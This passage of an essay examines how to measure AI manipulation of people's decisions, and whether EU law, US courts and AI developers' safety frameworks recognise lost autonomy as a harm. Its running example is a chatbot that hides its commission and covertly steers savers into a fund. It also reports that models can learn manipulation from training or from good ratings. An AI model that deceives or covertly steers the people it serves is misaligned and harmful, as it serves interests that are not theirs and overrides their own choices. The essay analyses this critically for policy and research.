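Researchers don't yet have a good way to measure the loss itself. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) reviews attempts to measure incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and finds many gaps. Susser and colleagues admit it is difficult to tell whether a particular person has been manipulated. They recommend asking instead whether the influencer concealed its efforts, exploited weaknesses and targeted individuals.

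This is practical advice for an investigator, and Akbulut's team similarly use the frequency of manipulative tactics as a proxy for process harm. But both methods measure what the influencer does. A count of tactics can show how often a model tries to interfere with people's reasoning, but not how often it succeeds. In the DeepMind policy experiments, more tactics did not mean significantly more changed minds.

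Users' reactions are also imperfect evidence. The Claude study looked for expressions of regret, such as "it wasn't me" from people who had sent chatbot-written messages. Regret is useful evidence, but it depends partly on luck. The saver is much more likely to regret investing her £700 if the fund falls, though the chatbot did the same thing to her either way. Approval is no more reliable, because users' ratings were positive more often for conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment than for conversations in general.

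Transcripts also seldom show what a person valued beforehand. The Claude study found severe potential for distorted value judgements in more than one in 10,000 conversations, but it detected no case where this had actually happened. Users could have kept to their own values, or it could equally be that nobody can recognise a value judgement adopted from Claude from a chat log alone.

An experiment could get closer by asking savers what they want from an investment, then randomly assigning them to a steering chatbot or an honest one. Afterwards, researchers would tell everyone what instructions their chatbot had, show them any facts it had left out, and let them change their decision before anyone knew how the funds had performed. If savers with the steering chatbot then moved 15% of their money out of the growth fund and those with the honest chatbot moved 4%, the difference of 11 percentage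 points would estimate how much of the decision people no longer endorsed once they knew how they had come to make it.

That estimate would have errors in both directions, because some people would change their decision out of annoyance with the company and others would leave it alone out of inertia. It would also miss the saver who would have put in £700 anyway, since she would look at the facts and confirm her choice. No measure based on changed decisions can detect such interference, so researchers would have to record the hidden steering separately and state that they were counting attempts.

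Detecting lasting damage to people's judgement would need a longer study. Six months later, researchers could give the same savers a new decision to make without a chatbot, and check whether they decide as well as people who have never used one.

None of these measures would show that the loss is bad for people in itself, but researchers could test whether people care about it for its own sake. They could offer savers two chatbots with the same guaranteed return and explain that one would steer users without their noticing. Because the returns are the same, a saver who paid £5 for the honest chatbot would be paying only to make her own decision. That would be good evidence of harm for anyone who thinks people's lives go well when they get what they want, though someone who thinks only experiences matter could still say she had wasted the money.

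## Do laws and AI developers recognise the harm?

European Union law names the loss of autonomy as a reason to ban manipulative AI, but the ban applies only if the manipulation also causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm of a more familiar kind. The ban is in Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and has applied since February 2025. US federal courts usually refuse to hear a complaint about lost autonomy unless the plaintiff also shows an injury they regard as concrete. The safety frameworks of large AI developers mostly concern harm on a far larger scale than the manipulation of one person's decision.

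### The four conditions of the European ban

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are the fullest official reading of the article. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission divides the article into four conditions, and a case must meet all of them. The first is that somebody markets, supplies or uses an AI system.

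The system must also use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Subliminal techniques work outside people's awareness, for example by flashing images too quickly to notice. On the Commission's reading, a technique can be "purposefully manipulative" even if no person intended the manipulation. A chatbot can meet this condition if it learned to manipulate people from its training data, or because manipulation earned it good ratings. The Commission makes an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

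The ban also covers techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, according to *Recital 29*, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act. The EU has therefore not adopted the view that manipulation is always hidden influence, although the Commission thinks most of it is.

The third condition is that the technique must materially distort someone's behaviour, or aim to. It must do so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Authorities can usually assess how the technique would affect an average member of the targeted group, without waiting for the effect to occur. In consumer law, the Court of Justice has held that even accurate information can mislead if its presentation distorts the decision. That could matter for a chatbot that lists true facts about an investment fund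 but omits its losses.

According to the Commission, people make an informed decision only if they know their options, the risks and benefits of those options, and how the AI system may affect their behaviour. The last requirement is demanding, and the saver with the commission-driven chatbot clearly does not meet it. If the article set no further conditions, it would come close to banning process harm.

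But the distorted behaviour must also cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to someone. Recital 29 refers to physical health, psychological health and financial interests. It mentions autonomy only when describing what manipulation does to people, not as an interest whose damage triggers the ban.

The European Commission says the ban is meant to protect autonomy and well-being, and objects to systems that reduce people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends". It is odd, then, that the guidelines exclude manipulation that is unlikely to cause significant harm. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to steer people away from smoking. Anyone who thinks hidden influence is bad for people in itself would want to know whether the smokers had agreed to it.

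### A customer who loses €66

Suppose the savings company offers its app in Ireland, and its chatbot secretly steers a customer into putting €300 more into the growth fund than she had planned. The fund falls, and she ends up €66 worse off than she would have been under her own plan.

| Condition | Does the case meet it? |
|---|---|
| An AI system on the market or in use | Yes: the company supplies the chatbot to its customers |
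| A manipulative or deceptive technique | Probably: the company conceals its commission and its instructions to the chatbot |
| A distorted and poorly informed decision | Probably: she invests €300 that she would otherwise have kept in the steady fund |
| Significant harm | Probably not: she loses €66 |

The last answer could change if she were very poor, or if the chatbot did this repeatedly. Under the Commission's guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how vulnerable the people affected are, and whether small harms add up. A loss of €66 every month for ten years would total €7,920.

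It is less clear whether authorities could add up small losses across different customers. The guidelines treat the number of people affected as relevant, but require the effect on each individual to be material and significant. On a strict reading, a chatbot that cost a million people €66 each would not break this rule, even though the losses would total €66 million.

If the fund had risen instead, the customer would have suffered no financial harm. The authorities could still ask whether the chatbot was likely to cause other customers serious losses, because the ban applies to systems regardless of how one investment turns out. But they would be assessing the risk of financial loss, not whether she had made her own decision.

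She has a better complaint under the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices. It prohibits misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. The European Commission acknowledges that consumer law does not require the harm to be significant.

### Does the threshold leave autonomy unprotected?

In *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Tegan Cohen (2023) criticised the Commission's original draft of the Act. That draft covered subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people made vulnerable by age or disability, but only where physical or psychological harm was likely. Cohen argued that it missed the main danger, that AI can find and exploit anyone's weaknesses, including those of people in no vulnerable group.

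Legislators have since addressed part of this objection. The European Parliament pushed for the Act to cover manipulative and deceptive techniques as well as subliminal ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, and the final Act also covers financial harm. When a system tailors its manipulation to a specific person, the guidelines allow authorities to consider the effect on that person.

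Cohen's point about manipulated voters also still applies. Someone manipulated into voting for a candidate loses "the authorship of their vote", but it would be hard to show that she had also suffered significant damage to her health or finances. The Commission accepts that such damage may come with wider harm to society, but does not list harm to society among the main types that trigger the ban. Consumer law won't help the voter either, because she hasn't bought anything.

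Leiser (2024), in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act*, found a similar gap in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries. That law forbids online platforms from deceiving or manipulating users through their interface design, but Leiser argues that it doesn't cover manipulation built into the underlying system. He looks to the AI Act to address this. But if the AI Act covers only significant harm, much minor manipulation built into these systems may remain lawful under both Acts.

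Supporters of the threshold can reply that a ban with such heavy penalties needs a limit that courts can apply. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants a narrow reading of the bans partly for this reason. Nobody yet has a good way to measure how much control over a decision a person has lost, whereas a judge can examine bank statements or medical records for evidence of financial or physical harm.

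This shows that the ban needs a limit, but not that it has to be limited to cases of damage. Courts applying the directive on unfair practices already ask whether a practice is likely to distort a consumer's decision, without asking how much she lost. A more convincing argument is that the largest fines should be kept for the worst cases and milder laws should deal with the rest. That works reasonably well for the customer who lost €66, but less well for the voter, who may not have a milder law to turn to.

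### Labels for chatbots and deepfakes

The AI Act's labelling duties apply whether or not anyone suffers damage. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots have had to tell users that they are dealing with AI, and deepfakes have had to carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). AI-generated content must also carry marks that software can read. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed this duty until 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before 2 August. Companies that fail to add these marks risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026).

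These rules protect a small part of how people decide. The savings chatbot could comply by disclosing that it is an AI, while still concealing that it earns the company a commission. A label tells viewers that a video is a deepfake, but experiments on warnings suggest that the video may still influence them.

Under the Commission's guidelines, a chatbot or deepfake that carries the required notice can still fall under the manipulation ban if it distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm. Leaving the label off a deepfake may itself count as a deceptive technique.

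### A ban that turns on consent

Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned "nudification" apps. The ban covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. A regulator has to establish whether the person consented, but does not have to prove that the material caused significant harm.

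A company breaks the rule if it supplies a system for this purpose, or if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of its system and it has not taken reasonable precautions. An organisation that uses someone else's system is liable only if it sets out to make such material. The ban does not cover cartoons or physically impossible bodies, but labelling an image "fake" does not exempt it.

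This is close to Kirkpatrick's view of deepfakes made without permission, but the ban only partly covers the case of a man who makes a sexual deepfake that nobody else will see. The Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, so the ban would probably not apply to him, though other laws may. The exemption would not cover the company that supplied his app.

The ban doesn't prove that legislators regard lost autonomy as a harm in itself. In the preamble, the European Union names personal autonomy among the rights at stake, but it also refers to serious and lasting psychological harm. Legislators may have thought this psychological harm so likely that nobody should have to prove it. Michael McNamara, one of the members who steered the law through the European Parliament, said in *AI Act*, Parliament's press release on the vote, that the apps' purpose was "humiliating,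 degrading and objectifying" people. His complaint is as much about how someone treats a person as about what happens to her afterwards.

The ban weakens the argument that courts need a threshold of damage, because they could use consent as a limit instead. Consent would be harder to apply to conversation, since nobody can approve every sentence in advance. But a rule could require the savings company to get the customer's agreement before its chatbot promotes a fund for commission.

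The new ban doesn't protect the investor shown in the company's fake video, because a false recommendation isn't intimate content. Under the AI Act, the investor has to rely mainly on the labelling duty, which was designed to protect viewers.

### Concrete injury in American courts

In the United States, a federal court may dismiss a claim about manipulation before considering whether the manipulation was wrong. The Constitution limits federal courts to real disputes, and the Supreme Court takes this to mean that a person who sues must have suffered a concrete injury.

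In *Spokeo v. Robins* (2016), Thomas Robins sued a people-search website over a profile that wrongly described him as wealthy and married, among other errors. The Supreme Court accepted that an intangible injury can be enough to sue in federal court, but held that a company's breach of a statute is not enough by itself. It sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether Robins had suffered a concrete injury.

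The Court was stricter in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit agency had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other serious criminals. It had sent reports on 1,853 of them to other businesses, and the Court allowed those people to seek damages because their injury resembled defamation. The other 6,332 could not seek damages because the false alerts had stayed in the agency's files. An intangible harm counts as concrete only if it has a close relationship to one that American courts have traditionally recognised.

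A saver whose chatbot secretly steered her into a profitable investment faces a similar problem to the 6,332. The company did something to her, but she can't point to any further consequence. She might compare the steering to fraud, but fraud claims usually require a loss. Trespass would be a more useful comparison, because landowners can traditionally sue trespassers who did no damage. But a judge would have to accept that interfering with someone's decision is similar enough to walking onto their land.

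The investor has a stronger legal claim, because American law has long allowed people to sue over the unauthorised commercial use of their name or face. Citron and Solove's proposal that judges recognise autonomy harms would help the saver too, but after *TransUnion* she would still need to show convincingly that her harm resembles one that courts have traditionally recognised.

If she had lost $66, she would have a concrete injury, because even a small financial loss counts. The American requirement therefore depends more on the kind of harm than the amount, whereas the European ban requires serious harm. The American requirement applies only to lawsuits in federal courts. State courts can follow their own rules, and the Federal Trade Commission, the main American consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive practices without showing that a particular customer lost money.

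### What developers look for

Large AI developers publish frameworks listing the dangerous abilities they will test their models for and what they will do if they find them. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold for harmful manipulation if someone could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, and this could reasonably be expected to cause severe harm on a large scale.

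This threshold is based on a model's ability to produce outcomes. Unlike the process measure that Akbulut and colleagues use at the same company, it does not count failed attempts, so a model that constantly tried to frighten people but had little success would not reach it.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Developers of the most capable models who sign its safety chapter agree to assess four specified risks, including harmful manipulation. The code describes this as the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, and emphasises influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

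However, the code addresses manipulation that targets large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. Developers that sign it must look for harmful manipulation, but they define the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The code sets no limit for either the process of manipulation or its outcome.

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models on persuasion, with the highest rating for a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework, which it reserved for severe harms such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would deal with persuasion in other ways, including limiting political campaigning with its products and investigating influence operations.

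The 2025 framework therefore measures neither the process nor the outcome of manipulation. OpenAI's Model Spec, a separate document on how its models should behave, forbids them to manipulate users in pursuit of their own agenda. This rule concerns the process, but it doesn't set a level of manipulation at which OpenAI would hold back a model. OpenAI has still committed to assessing harmful manipulation by signing the EU code.

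The savings chatbot would probably not come near any of these thresholds. Developers wrote the frameworks to prevent disasters, so the fact that they don't cover a customer who loses €66 is not much of a criticism. But a model can pass every test in them and still be very good at steering her into the wrong fund without her noticing.
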